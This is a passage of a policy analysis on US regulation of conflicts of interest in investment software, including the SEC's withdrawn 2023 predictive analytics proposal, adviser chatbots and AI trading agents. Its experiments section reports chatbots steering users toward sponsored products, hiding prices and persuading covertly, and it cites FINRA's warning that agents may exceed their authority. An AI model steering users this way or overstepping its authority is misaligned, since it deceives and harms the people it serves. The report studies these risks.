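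Reputation might protect clients better than disclosure. In Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, advisers gave clients information about the values of jars of coins and had an incentive to make one jar seem more valuable. Deck and Tracy concluded that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But competition works best when clients can tell whether the advice was good, and a robo-adviser's client may never learn what another portfolio would have earned her.

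Other experiments have found disclosure more effective, but researchers disagree about how far to trust those results. Cain and Banker argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. If they are right, disclosure may be least effective for the accidental biases that worried the SEC, since those don't involve deliberate lying.

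This research gives the SEC good reason to doubt that disclosure reliably protects customers. It supports the proposed remedy less strongly, because an experiment that compares disclosed conflicts with hidden ones cannot show whether firms would succeed in neutralizing conflicts.

### How the proposal would have applied to Schwab

The proposal's definition left out affiliates, so the SEC would first have had to show that Schwab's preset cash levels served the advisory firm's own interest as well as its bank's.

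Schwab might also have argued that its technology did not take any such interest into consideration, because people had set the cash levels and the software only applied them. This argument would probably have failed, because the SEC used the case to illustrate the conflicts it wanted firms to look for, and accepting it would have let a firm avoid the rule by having an employee type in the number.

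The next question would have been whether the cash levels put Schwab's interest ahead of its clients'. That depends on what the portfolio is compared with, and the SEC did not say which comparison to use. Almost any robo-adviser that supports itself this way would look bad next to the same free portfolio with less cash, but some might look quite good next to a portfolio that holds less cash and charges a fee, especially for clients with small balances.

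Schwab would have had trouble with either. Its own data had predicted lower returns for the same risk, and in Backend Benchmarking's later simulation the client did better holding bonds and paying a fee than holding the cash. Schwab could not have known the simulation's results, but it would have needed a reasonable basis to believe that the cash levels did not put its own interest first.

If it had none, it would have had to set the levels without regard to the bank's revenue, or pay clients enough interest that the bank no longer gained from holding more of their cash. Either change would probably have forced it to charge a fee or find another source of income. Under the proposal, it could not have kept the cash levels even if its brochure had disclosed the conflict perfectly, and clients who understood the cost and still preferred a free account might have lost it.

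## Why the proposal was opposed and withdrawn

The SEC accepted public comments on the proposal until October 10, 2023. Better Markets called it "essential to protect investors", and NASAA supported it with some changes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, ICI, SIFMA and the Investment Adviser Association strongly criticized it, according to Powell's *Investor Advisory Committee recommends scaling down SEC’s predictive analytics proposal* (2024). The two dissenting commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, had already explained their objections on the day of the vote.

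### Spreadsheets, calculators and abacuses

Uyeda's *Statement on the Proposals re: Conflicts of Interest* (2023) called the proposal "breathtakingly broad". He thought covered technology could include an electronic calculator, an app that shows how a different mix of stocks, bonds and cash would change someone's retirement savings, and, on a literal reading, an abacus. A firm might then spend hours documenting why using its desktop calculator created no conflict of interest. Peirce asked the SEC's staff whether they meant to include Excel spreadsheets and the formulas firms use to price securities.

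The SEC did mean the rule to cover some spreadsheets, but it expected less work from firms that used them, because someone could read the formulas and confirm that none gave weight to the firm's revenue. There is good reason not to exempt spreadsheets altogether, since one cell that adds the firm's revenue from each fund to that fund's score can bias a recommendation as effectively as a neural network can. If the rule had covered only AI, a firm could have avoided it by using a simpler tool with the same bias.

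This justifies covering a spreadsheet that ranks funds, but not a calculator. A calculator has no stored preferences, so any bias has to come from the numbers someone types in. The SEC could have excluded tools that only do the arithmetic a user enters and lost very little.

### Was the proposal neutral about technology?

Peirce rejected the SEC's claim that the proposal was technology neutral, because it would have put certain tools through a "uniquely onerous review". She pointed out that earlier technologies had also helped firms reach more customers quickly, and asked why the SEC was singling out the tools covered by the proposal. She also questioned whether AI's complexity justified special rules, suggesting that humans are even more complex.

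Humans are more complex than software, but special rules already apply to them. Regulation Best Interest, for example, requires brokers to mitigate the conflicts of "natural persons" who work for them. An additional duty for software would have made the treatment of humans and software more equal. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, also has a rule for "investment analysis tools", which simulate how likely various investment outcomes are. Brokers that offer these tools must explain the tools' method and limitations, and disclose whether the tools favor certain securities.

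Peirce's argument was stronger for opaque models, whose reasoning nobody can follow, because a firm that could not identify all of a model's conflicts might have had to modify or abandon the model. The proposed rule would have been much harsher on these models than on others, although its wording treated all technologies alike.

She also asked how a firm could know it had tested enough to find one conflicted factor among thousands. The SEC described how a firm could test a model without finding the factor, by recording what the model recommends, measuring the results for both the investor and the firm, and comparing them with the results of alternative versions of the model.

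For example, a firm might run 10,000 invented customers through its model and through a second version trained without old sales records. If the original model recommends the firm's own fund to 6,000 of them and the second version to 4,000, the records have probably introduced a bias, even if nobody can say which records caused it. The firm would then have to check whether the extra 2,000 customers were worse off.

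A firm can use this test to find a bias it suspects, but cannot use it to prove that there are no others. The firm has to think of the sales records before it can remove them, and the second version may also be biased. Peirce's question was still fair because the SEC did not say how much testing was enough.

### Did existing duties already cover the problem?

Both dissenters thought the proposal was unnecessary because advisers and brokers already had duties to deal with conflicts, and the SEC had strengthened those duties as recently as 2019. Peirce wrote that the agency could already pursue bad actors, and suggested guidance or a roundtable on AI that adapts over time. She cited 2021 letters from Wealthfront, Morgan Stanley and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calling the existing rules adequate.

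Past enforcement cases partly support this objection. The SEC penalized Schwab, Wahed and, in 2026, Ally under the Advisers Act without any special rule for algorithms. But those firms knew the facts they failed to disclose, so the cases don't show that existing duties would lead a firm to find a bias it hadn't noticed.

Gensler's main reply was that some prompts influence investors without being advice or recommendations. In the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*, he recalled that his mother dressed him in green and his identical twin in red, so he might now respond less favorably to green prompts. An app that detected this could stop showing him green buttons, either to help him make better decisions or to earn more from him.

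The rules against fraud and FINRA's requirement that brokers' communications be fair and balanced would do little to address a conflict of interest in the color of a button, which was Gensler's example. The example also shows how widely firms might have had to search for conflicts, because few compliance departments review button colors for them.

Uyeda argued that if the problem was this gap in Regulation Best Interest, the SEC should have limited the proposal to it. The SEC had considered covering only brokers' use of covered technology outside recommendations, but decided that this would leave out too many interactions. The narrower rule would also have required stricter procedures for a general notification than for a personal recommendation, and a broker whose app provided both would have had to run two systems.

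The SEC also considered a compromise. Every firm would have had to look for conflicts and document them, but only brokers would have had to eliminate or neutralize them, and only in interactions that didn't involve recommendations. This might well have been a better rule. It would have filled the gap in Regulation Best Interest and made advisers search their software for bias, while still letting them rely on disclosure and consent for conflicts they could explain. The SEC's main objection was that investors would lose the benefit of having conflicts removed from advice and recommendations, though existing duties already cover both.

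### What compliance would have cost

The SEC separately estimated the cost of finding, assessing and removing conflicts for firms using simple technology, such as spreadsheets or basic algorithms, and for firms using complex technology, such as machine learning or large datasets. It assumed that an hour of staff time costs $446.

| | Simple technology | Complex technology |
|---|---|---|
| Initial work per firm | 25 hours, or $11,150 | 350 hours, or $156,100 |
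| Yearly work per firm | 12.5 hours, or $5,575 | 175 hours, or $78,050 |
| Number of firms | 16,182 | 1,798 |
| Initial cost for all firms | $180.4 million | $280.7 million |
| Yearly cost for all firms | $90.2 million | $140.3 million |

The total comes to about $461 million at first and $231 million a year. (A note under the SEC's own table gives 17,719 firms with simple technology instead of 16,182, which would add about $17 million to the initial cost.)

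Peirce found these hours hard to reconcile with the process the SEC had described, and asked what a firm with simple technology would look like. Her doubts seem justified, because an adviser with 50 spreadsheets would have had half an hour to examine each one, decide whether any conflict put the firm's interests first, and fix the problem.

The total also depends heavily on the SEC's assumption that only a tenth of firms used complex technology. A firm that used a language model only to draft its advertisements would presumably have counted as one of them. If half of all firms had used complex technology, the initial cost would have been about $1.5 billion.

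The table leaves out most of the paperwork costs. The SEC estimated that a firm would spend $14,610 a year on written policies, $18,955 on describing its technology, $2,230 on an annual review and $7,622 on records. If every firm paid all of these costs, each would spend $43,417 a year and the whole industry about $780 million. Adding the costs in the table would bring the total to about $1 billion a year. The SEC cautioned that most of these paperwork figures did not represent the full economic cost.

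On these figures, a firm with simple technology would have spent nearly eight times as much on paperwork as on looking for and removing conflicts. This supports Uyeda's warning that the proposal would encourage a "check the box" mentality.

Whether $1 billion a year is too much depends on how much harm the rule would have prevented, and the SEC described the benefits only in general terms. For a rough comparison, Backend Benchmarking's lower estimate is that Schwab's cash allocations cost clients $531 million over six years, or about $89 million a year. The proposal would have had to prevent about a dozen conflicts that costly for its benefits to match its cost. That seems like a lot, given how few robo-advisers are as large as Schwab's. But a small bias in a popular trading app could cost customers a great deal in total, and nobody has measured how common such biases are.

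### Tools that firms might have given up

Uyeda and Peirce both expected firms to abandon useful technology. The SEC also acknowledged that compliance costs might deter a firm from offering automated advice, and that investors would then lose the benefits and perhaps pay more for other services. A firm might even give up a tool that had no conflicts because it could not afford to prove this. Other firms might update their software less often, since they would have to review and document each material change.

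The rule would have cost small firms more per client than large ones. Including paperwork, an adviser with simple technology and 200 clients would have paid about $49,000 a year, or $245 per client. A robo-adviser with complex technology and a million clients would have paid about $121,000, or 12 cents per client. The SEC wrote that the rule "could" make it harder for smaller firms to compete, and Peirce asked why it hadn't written "would".

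The SEC thought outside developers might reduce this disadvantage by selling software that already complied with the rule. A developer can test one program and spread the cost over hundreds of small advisers. But each adviser would still have had to check how the program worked with its own products and fees, because neutral software may no longer be neutral if a firm enters its own revenue as an input.

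In the SEC's view, slower development could also benefit investors if it kept flawed products off the market. Investors might trust automated services more if they knew that firms had removed the worst conflicts, and competition might shift towards fees and quality. These benefits are plausible but less certain than the compliance costs, partly because many customers would probably never have heard of the rule.

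Losing a tool also matters less if it mainly serves to encourage trading. Customers might have been better off if compliance costs had led their broker to drop a model that chose the most tempting notification for each of them. But it would have been a real loss if a small adviser had stopped using software that rebalanced portfolios cheaply. The SEC's estimates do not separate these outcomes.

### The push for a narrower rule

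On March 7, 2024, a majority of the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended scaling the proposal back, according to Powell. The committee wanted "covered technology" to mean AI and predictive analytics that pose risks of their own, which would have excluded most spreadsheets. It also wanted "investor interaction" to cover only technology that deals directly with investors or helps someone do so. It recommended that firms eliminate or mitigate conflicts under the existing rules when disclosure was inadequate. The committee also suggested clarifying what counts as a recommendation under Regulation Best Interest, which might have brought some prompts under that rule.

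Two members dissented. Cristina Martin Firvida, the SEC's Investor Advocate, argued that if the rule covered only exceptionally complex and opaque technology, firms should not be allowed to rely on disclosure alone. Leslie Van Buskirk, Wisconsin's securities administrator, thought the recommendation would remove the proposal's main benefit, which was to make firms deal with conflicts as early as possible.

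Martin Firvida identified a weakness in the majority's position. The committee wanted to exempt spreadsheets and other easy cases from the rule and put more emphasis on disclosure for opaque models, where disclosure works worst. A narrower rule would have been more consistent if it had kept the duty to eliminate or neutralize conflicts in those models.

Uyeda had raised a procedural problem with narrowing the proposal. A final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposed one, meaning the public could reasonably have expected it. He complained that the SEC had recently been proposing extreme rules, letting commenters focus on the extreme parts, and then adopting something the public had never seen in full. The more the SEC changed this proposal in response to criticism, the more vulnerable the final rule would have been to a lawsuit on that ground.

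### The Fifth Circuit's ruling on the SEC's authority

The SEC based the adviser rule on section 211(h) of the Advisers Act and the broker rule on section 15(l) of the Securities Exchange Act. Congress added both sections, which have nearly identical wording, through section 913 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Under section 211(h), the SEC can restrict "certain sales practices, conflicts of interest, and compensation schemes" that it considers contrary to the public interest and the protection of investors.

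Critics had questioned the SEC's authority from the start. Peirce asked whether the agency could regulate broker interactions that were not recommendations, or whether this was "a backdoor attempt to expand Regulation Best Interest". Four Republican members of Congress wrote that the SEC should seek explicit authority if it wanted to become a technology regulator, according to *Wagner, Hill, Hagerty, Rounds Slam SEC's Predictive Data Proposal*, from Rep. Wagner's office.

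In June 2024, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled on section 211(h) in a case about different rules (Fifth Circuit, 2024). The SEC had adopted those rules in August 2023 for advisers to private funds, such as hedge funds and private equity funds, which are generally open only to institutions and wealthy people. Six industry groups, including the National Association of Private Fund Managers, sued, and the court struck down all the rules.

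The SEC argued that section 211(h) protects all investors because Congress wrote "investors" there instead of "retail customers", the term it used in most of section 913. The court accepted that the text supported this reading "at first blush", but thought Congress was unlikely to have changed the subject in the middle of a section about retail investment. Congress had also addressed private funds in a separate part of the Dodd-Frank Act, more than 250 pages earlier. The court therefore held that section 211(h) applies only to retail customers.

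The court also held that the SEC could not rely on section 206(4), its power to prevent fraud by advisers. The SEC must define a fraudulent practice before adopting measures reasonably designed to prevent it, and the court found that the agency had largely failed to define one. The 2023 proposal would have had similar trouble because it covered conflicts that a firm had fully disclosed, which are hard to describe as fraud.

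Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Vacates SEC Private Fund Adviser Rules in Full* (2024) warned that the ruling could affect the predictive analytics proposal because the adviser rule depended on section 211(h). The ruling did not threaten every part of the proposal equally:

| Part of the proposal | Legal risk after the ruling |
|---|---|
| Advisers' dealings with investors in hedge funds | Very high, because the court had excluded these investors |
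| Advisers' dealings with pension funds and other institutions | High, because institutions are not retail customers |
| Robo-advisers' dealings with individual clients | Low |
| Brokers' recommendations to individuals | Low |
| Brokers' prompts that are not recommendations | Uncertain |

The last row matters most for trading apps. The broker rule covered only individuals investing for personal purposes, but the Dodd-Frank Act's definition of a retail customer is narrower. It includes only people who have received *personalized* investment advice, as Judge Engelhardt (2024) noted in *NA of Private Fund Managers v. SEC*. Someone who receives the same notification as a million other people may not meet that definition.

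The ruling left open whether the SEC had power over the prompts that Regulation Best Interest does not cover. A broker could have used the ruling to argue that it did not. The SEC could have replied that the court did not interpret section 15(l), and that the court said section 211(h) also extends to prospective retail customers, who may not yet have received any advice.

Other appeals courts could also have read the law differently. But anyone harmed by an Advisers Act rule can challenge it in the circuit where they live or have their main office. The National Association of Private Fund Managers is based in Texas, and another industry group could have challenged the adviser rule in the same way. The SEC could have reduced the risk by limiting that rule to retail clients, an option it had already requested comments on.

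### The end of the proposal

On March 12, 2024, five days after the advisory committee's vote, the SEC corrected the proposal by adding a sentence saying where to find a summary of it. A law passed on July 25, 2023, the day before the SEC voted on the proposal, required agencies to post summaries of 100 words or less for proposed rules. The correction changed nothing else and was unrelated to the committee's criticisms. The SEC made the same kind of correction to another of its proposals that day.

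The proposal was still pending when the administration changed in January 2025. Gensler left, and Uyeda served as acting chair until Paul Atkins took over in April. Peirce also remained on the Commission, so both dissenters were in office when it decided what to do with the proposal.

On June 12, 2025, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others, including two that might have covered conflicts outside the predictive analytics rule. One was Regulation Best Execution, the separate proposal on order routing from December 2022. The other would have set standards for how advisers oversee outside service providers, which could have included the developers of their algorithms.

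The SEC gave no reasons for the withdrawal in its notice. It said only that it did not intend to adopt the proposals and would issue a new proposed rule if it decided to act in any of these areas. It did not mention the cost estimates, the Fifth Circuit or the breadth of the definitions, or say whether it thought conflicts in predictive technology were a problem.

The closest thing to an official explanation is Atkins's testimony to Congress nine days earlier, quoted in Seward & Kissel's *SEC Withdraws 14 Proposed Rules Impacting Investment Advisers, Investment Companies and Broker-Dealers*. He promised longer comment periods and more attention to "how rules overlap and how regulatory burdens build". This fits the dissenters' complaint that the proposal duplicated existing duties, but Atkins was describing his approach to rules in general.

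Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* (2025) noted that most observers had doubted the new Commission would adopt the proposals. The Insured Retirement Institute, which had lobbied for withdrawal or major changes, welcomed the withdrawal and described the predictive analytics proposal as broad and prescriptive, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*.

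To revive the 2023 proposal, the SEC would have to publish a new one, accept comments again and justify the costs again, probably with more recent figures on how many firms use complex models. It had apparently not done so by October 2026.

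## Chatbots and AI agents that advise on investments or trade

Because the SEC withdrew its 2023 proposal, regulators must also rely on older law for software that converses with users or trades on its own. That law imposes duties on firms and people, not programs, so a chatbot's legal position depends mainly on who runs it. For the same statement about a fund, one operator may owe a fiduciary duty, another a narrower duty, and a third possibly none.

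### A registered adviser's chatbot

A registered adviser is responsible for what its chatbot tells clients. It owes them the same duties of care and loyalty whether its program displays a portfolio or explains one. Section 206 also prohibits fraud on prospective clients, including people who ask the chatbot questions before opening an account.

Suppose an adviser instructs its chatbot to suggest the firm's own bond fund whenever a client asks for something safe. Hiding this instruction probably violates section 206(2), even if the fund is a good one. With full disclosure and consent, the adviser can keep the instruction for clients whose best interest the fund serves. A hidden instruction might be fairly easy to prove if investigators obtained the chatbot's standing instructions, because operators usually write them in plain language.

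A preference that a model picked up in training is harder to classify. A licensed model might favor the largest fund companies because they appear most often in its training data. An adviser that earns nothing from those companies has no conflict, but it may breach its duty of care if it never checks whether the model's suggestions make sense. If the adviser is one of those companies, it has a conflict because it profits from the bias.

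An adviser cannot escape these duties by displaying a disclaimer under the chat window. On October 30, 2026, the SEC announced a settlement with an adviser over, among other things, a hedge clause (contract language that limits a firm's liability). According to Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *SEC Watch* (2026), the SEC considered the clause misleading to retail clients. The case did not involve a chatbot, but a notice that "the firm accepts no responsibility for AI output" could mislead clients similarly.

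SEC officials have been more interested in encouraging such chatbots than in restricting them. Daly (2025), in *Remarks To The American Bar Association*, suggested pairing a mutual fund's hundreds of pages of offering documents with an adviser's AI agent, so that investors could ask questions instead of reading everything. Brian Daly directs the SEC's Division of Investment Management, which issued the 2017 guidance on robo-advisers. He left open what he called "real regulatory questions": whether the agent's output would be marketing material or investment advice, when the agent itself would need to register, and whether the adviser, the developer or a third-party platform would be liable for bad advice.

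The Advisers Act defines an adviser as a "person", meaning a human being or a company, so a program cannot register as one, though the firm behind it may have to. An adviser that uses someone else's model remains liable to its own clients. It is harder to say whether a program's output is advice, partly because a fund manager's client is normally the fund, not the people who invest in it. A fund company's chatbot might therefore answer questions from people who are not the company's clients. The rules against misleading fund investors would still apply, but the full fiduciary duty might not.

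Daly returned to the idea in February 2026, describing an agent that could answer questions about a fund's fees, redemptions and conflicts of interest. Tunstall (2026), in *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation And Industry Dialogue*, reports that he called the liability problems "solvable". Such an agent could help clients who would never open the brochure. But the firm that profits from a conflict would also run the agent that explains it. If a million clients each asked one question about conflicts and the agent answered 99% of them correctly, 10,000 clients would get a wrong answer, and the firm might not know which ones.

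By October, Daly was telling advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands" and warning that guidance may be "too limited and too late" (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*). That is reasonable advice for a firm deciding how to test its chatbot. It is less helpful on registration and liability, because a firm cannot settle on its own which law applies to it.

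### A broker's agent that places trades

An AI agent is a system that can take a series of actions for its user with little supervision. If a broker-dealer's own agent suggests a stock and the customer approves the purchase, the broker has made a recommendation and must comply with Regulation Best Interest. A hidden preference for stocks or strategies that earn the broker more would therefore be unlawful.

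A broker whose AI agent manages whole accounts without asking customers to approve trades would probably be acting as an investment adviser and owe those customers a fiduciary duty. The Advisers Act exempts a broker only if its advice is "solely incidental" to its brokerage business and it receives no special compensation for the advice. In another interpretation from June 2019, the SEC said that unlimited discretion over a customer's account is not solely incidental, although temporary or limited discretion can be.

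Anderson (2026), in *AI, Cybersecurity And Digital Assets*, makes a similar distinction. Telling a system to buy a set number of shares if the price reaches a certain level is a more convenient way to place an ordinary order, but a customer who tells it to develop a strategy from overnight news and carry it out has delegated the investment decision. Many instructions will fall in between, such as "Buy the dip in chip stocks, but don't go crazy", which leaves the agent to choose the companies, amounts and timing.

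The main products so far avoid some of these issues because a third party supplies the agent. On May 27, 2026, Robinhood launched Agentic Trading, which lets customers connect third-party AI agents to their accounts through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to outside software. The agents can trade shares, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026).

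In a letter to SEC Chair Paul Atkins on June 23, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats quoted and paraphrased brokers' disclosures about AI agents. Brokers state that they may not guarantee that an agent's output is accurate or suitable, and do not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit the agents. The lawmakers did not name a company, but Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* linked the letter to Robinhood's launch less than a month earlier.

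If those statements are true, the broker has probably not recommended the agent's trades, so Regulation Best Interest would not apply to them. The broker would then have no duty to ask whether the agent's strategy suits the customer, but it must still seek good execution for the orders, follow the antifraud rules and protect customers' information.

The broker can still profit from the agent's behavior. A broker that receives 20 cents per order from a market maker would earn about $1,000 a year from an agent that trades 20 times every trading day. The broker would not need notifications or on-screen confetti to keep the agent trading at that rate.

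The broker may also influence the agent through the information it supplies. Suppose an agent requests a list of stocks worth considering from the broker's server, and the server returns one with the most heavily traded options contracts at the top. If the broker sent that list to a person as a tailored suggestion, it might well be a recommendation. But regulators developed the "call to action" test for human readers, and it is unclear how it applies when another company's software receives the list. A broker that deliberately exploited this could face a fraud case, but one whose ranking happened to encourage trading would be much harder to pursue.

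The lawmakers asked Atkins 13 questions and requested answers by July 31. They wanted to know whether a customer's use of a third-party agent relieves the broker of any of its obligations, when an agent or its developer must register, and whether agents or the people controlling them must disclose conflicts. They also asked whether the SEC had approved the launches or considered limits on funding and order sizes. They warned that training data may favor certain issuers or products, and that many agents with similar training might trade in the same direction at once. They encouraged the SEC to revisit the issues in the 2023 proposal.

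*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reports finding no public answer from the SEC as of August 13. The SEC may have replied privately, and lawmakers in the minority party cannot force it to reply. But brokers, developers and customers still lack an official statement of who is responsible for an agent's trades.

In its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report, published in December 2025, FINRA had already warned that AI agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, or reach decisions through steps that are hard to trace. It also warned that a badly designed reward function, the score a system learns to maximize, could lead an agent to harm investors. FINRA suggested limiting what agents can do, recording their actions and deciding where a person must step in. The report creates no new obligations, and brokers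 can most easily follow its advice for agents they run themselves.

### A general-purpose chatbot asked what to buy

Many people will ask a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT for investment advice instead of an adviser or broker. Whether the chatbot's developer owes them any legal duties depends first on whether it meets the Advisers Act's definition of an investment adviser. A person meets the definition by being in the business of advising others, for compensation, about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. The advice can be direct or "through publications or writings".

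A developer could meet each part of this definition. SEC staff have long interpreted compensation to include any economic benefit, so a monthly subscription might count even though it also pays for help with recipes and homework. Advice does not have to be the developer's main business. The developer could reply that it sells a general tool and does not hold itself out as an adviser. This argument is reasonable but weaker if the developer advertises the chatbot's skill with portfolios or builds features for investors.

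The Act excludes the publisher of a "bona fide" newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The Supreme Court explained this exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory company until the SEC revoked its registration in 1981, after he was convicted of several offenses, including misappropriating a client's funds. He kept publishing investment newsletters for paying subscribers, and the SEC sued to stop him.

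The Court ruled for Lowe. Justice Stevens read the exclusion as protecting publications that offer impersonal advice to the general public. A "bona fide" publication contains disinterested commentary, not promotional material from a tout, and one of "regular" circulation is not timed to particular market events. Lowe's newsletters qualified despite his criminal record because their advice was not tailored to any subscriber's portfolio and there was no evidence that he was promoting securities in which he had an interest. Three other justices agreed with the result but would have based it on the First Amendment.

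A chatbot resembles Lowe's newsletters in some ways. Its developer offers the same product to millions of people, has no personal relationship with them, and may have no stake in which shares they buy. If a user asks for an explanation of bond yields, the answer is close to a magazine article. But if she enters her age, salary, debts and current holdings, and asks which of three funds to sell, the answer is written for her alone. It therefore has no general circulation, and it is personal in the way that mattered most to the Court. The first answer probably has a much stronger claim to the exclusion than the second.

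No court appears to have applied *Lowe* to a general-purpose chatbot. A court that did would also have to consider free speech, since the Supreme Court interpreted the Act partly to avoid a constitutional conflict. A developer that had to register would owe a fiduciary duty to anyone it counted as a client, which might lead it to block investment questions altogether. Users who cannot afford an adviser would then lose a source of help that is often better than a friend's tip.

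If a fund company secretly paid the developer to have its funds mentioned favorably, the commentary would no longer be disinterested, so the developer might lose the exclusion and become an adviser with an undisclosed conflict. Even if the developer kept the exclusion, section 17(b) of the Securities Act of 1933 forbids anyone to publicize a security in return for payment from its issuer, an underwriter or a dealer without disclosing the payment and its amount. That law applies to newsletters and celebrities, and presumably to AI companies.

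The table sets out how the likely answer changes with the source of the preference.

| Hidden reason for the chatbot's answer | If the developer is an adviser | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| A fund company pays for favorable mentions of its fund | Unlawful | Unlawful under section 17(b) |
| A brokerage pays for new customers, and the chatbot recommends opening an account there | Probably unlawful | Possibly a deceptive practice under consumer protection law |
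| The model absorbed a preference for famous funds from its training data | Possibly a breach of the duty of care | Probably lawful |

The second row may be the most important in practice. Section 17(b) covers descriptions of a security, and a brokerage account is not a security. A developer could therefore be paid for sending beginners to the brokerage app that makes the most money from them, without recommending any share or fund.

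### Experiments on commercially steered models

The harm a hidden preference could do depends on how readily models follow it and how often users notice. Researchers have begun to measure both, mostly with ordinary consumer products.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in situations where the company running the chatbot would benefit from a sponsored product but the user would be better off with something else. A majority of the models favored the company over the user in many of these situations. In 83% of trials, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative. GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase to bring up sponsored options in 94% of trials, and Qwen 3 Next concealed prices in unfavorable comparisons in 24%. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently, but these results came from commercial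 models that nobody had specially trained to favor the company.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 participants each chose an e-book from a large catalog, using either a conventional search engine or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When search results displayed sponsored books prominently, 22.4% of participants chose one, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot tried to persuade participants to choose a sponsored book, 61.2% did.

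Most participants did not notice the steering, and fewer than 10% detected it when the researchers told the model to conceal its intent. Labeling the books "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the effect. This suggests that a label may not be enough to deal with the problem, but a label is much less than full and fair disclosure, since it does not tell the user what the company earns or which alternatives the chatbot passed over. People may also be easier to persuade about an e-book than about their savings, because choosing the wrong e-book does them little harm.

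*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi et al., 2025) reports a laboratory study of whether 64 participants could tell good investment advice from bad when it came from an AI model. The study did not test sponsorship. When the model misunderstood a participant's preferences, it could direct them towards unsuitable assets. Participants were largely insensitive to the quality of the advice, and they were more satisfied with a version with an extroverted personality even though its advice was worse.

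The sample was small, and participants were not making decisions about their real savings. Still, steering is probably especially hard to notice in investing. A reader knows within a chapter whether she likes a book, but an investor may need ten years to learn that a fund was mediocre, and even then she may blame the market. This evidence suggests that customers are unlikely to find a hidden preference themselves, so detecting one depends a good deal on what regulators look for.

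### From loyalty to care?

The official documents of 2025 and 2026 somewhat support the view that regulators are shifting their focus from loyalty to care when they scrutinize investment software. The 2023 proposal was about whose interest a model served, but officials have since mostly discussed whether AI systems are accurate, supervised and suitable.

The SEC's examination priorities for fiscal year 2027, released on October 23, 2026, fit this pattern. (They refer to AI as "super intelligence", following an executive order.) According to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026), examiners will check whether firms describe their use of AI fairly and accurately, whether their operations and controls match their disclosures, and whether their algorithms lead to advice consistent with investors' profiles or stated strategies. The first two checks are about honesty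 and the third is about care, but none covers whether the algorithm favors the firm.

The same priorities also emphasize the duty of loyalty. Examiners will review how advisers handle economic conflicts that could affect their advice, including fee rebates and cash management, according to Legal 500's *SEC Fiscal Year 2027 Exam Priorities For Investment Advisers* (2026). The SEC has also pursued such conflicts in enforcement cases. In the October 30 settlement, it also alleged that the adviser had not disclosed that its affiliated broker-dealer marked up interest on customers' margin loans from 2018 to 2023, or that the affiliate received revenue based on clients' money in cash sweep funds. The SEC had settled with Ally over its robo-adviser's cash earlier in the year.

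The SEC is still interested in loyalty, but it has largely kept its questions about loyalty separate from its questions about AI. This is not entirely new, because the staff's 2017 guidance also had very little on firms' own conflicts. The 2023 proposal was the exception. Proskauer's *A “Super Intelligent” SEC Examination?* (2026) describes the SEC as now examining firms' use of AI under existing, technology-neutral obligations, which include the duty of loyalty.

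The separation could still lead examiners to miss some software that favors the firm over its clients. Suppose two index funds suit a client equally well, but the adviser's chatbot always suggests the adviser's own fund, which charges 0.30% a year, over one that charges 0.05%. On $50,000, the client pays an extra $125 a year. The advice fits her profile, and if the firm has never claimed that its chatbot looks for the cheapest fund, its operations match its disclosures. The chatbot might pass all three AI checks. An examiner reviewing the firm's conflicts would see that it earns fees from its own funds, but if the brochure disclosed this in general terms, he might have no reason to look at the chatbot.

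To catch this, an examiner would have to compare what the firm earns from each product with how often the chatbot suggests it. He would need a large sample of conversations and the revenue figures, which examiners were already asking for in 2017, but he would not need to examine the model's inner workings. According to Proskauer, the SEC now plans to use AI in its examinations to detect patterns across complex datasets, and this comparison would be a good use for it.
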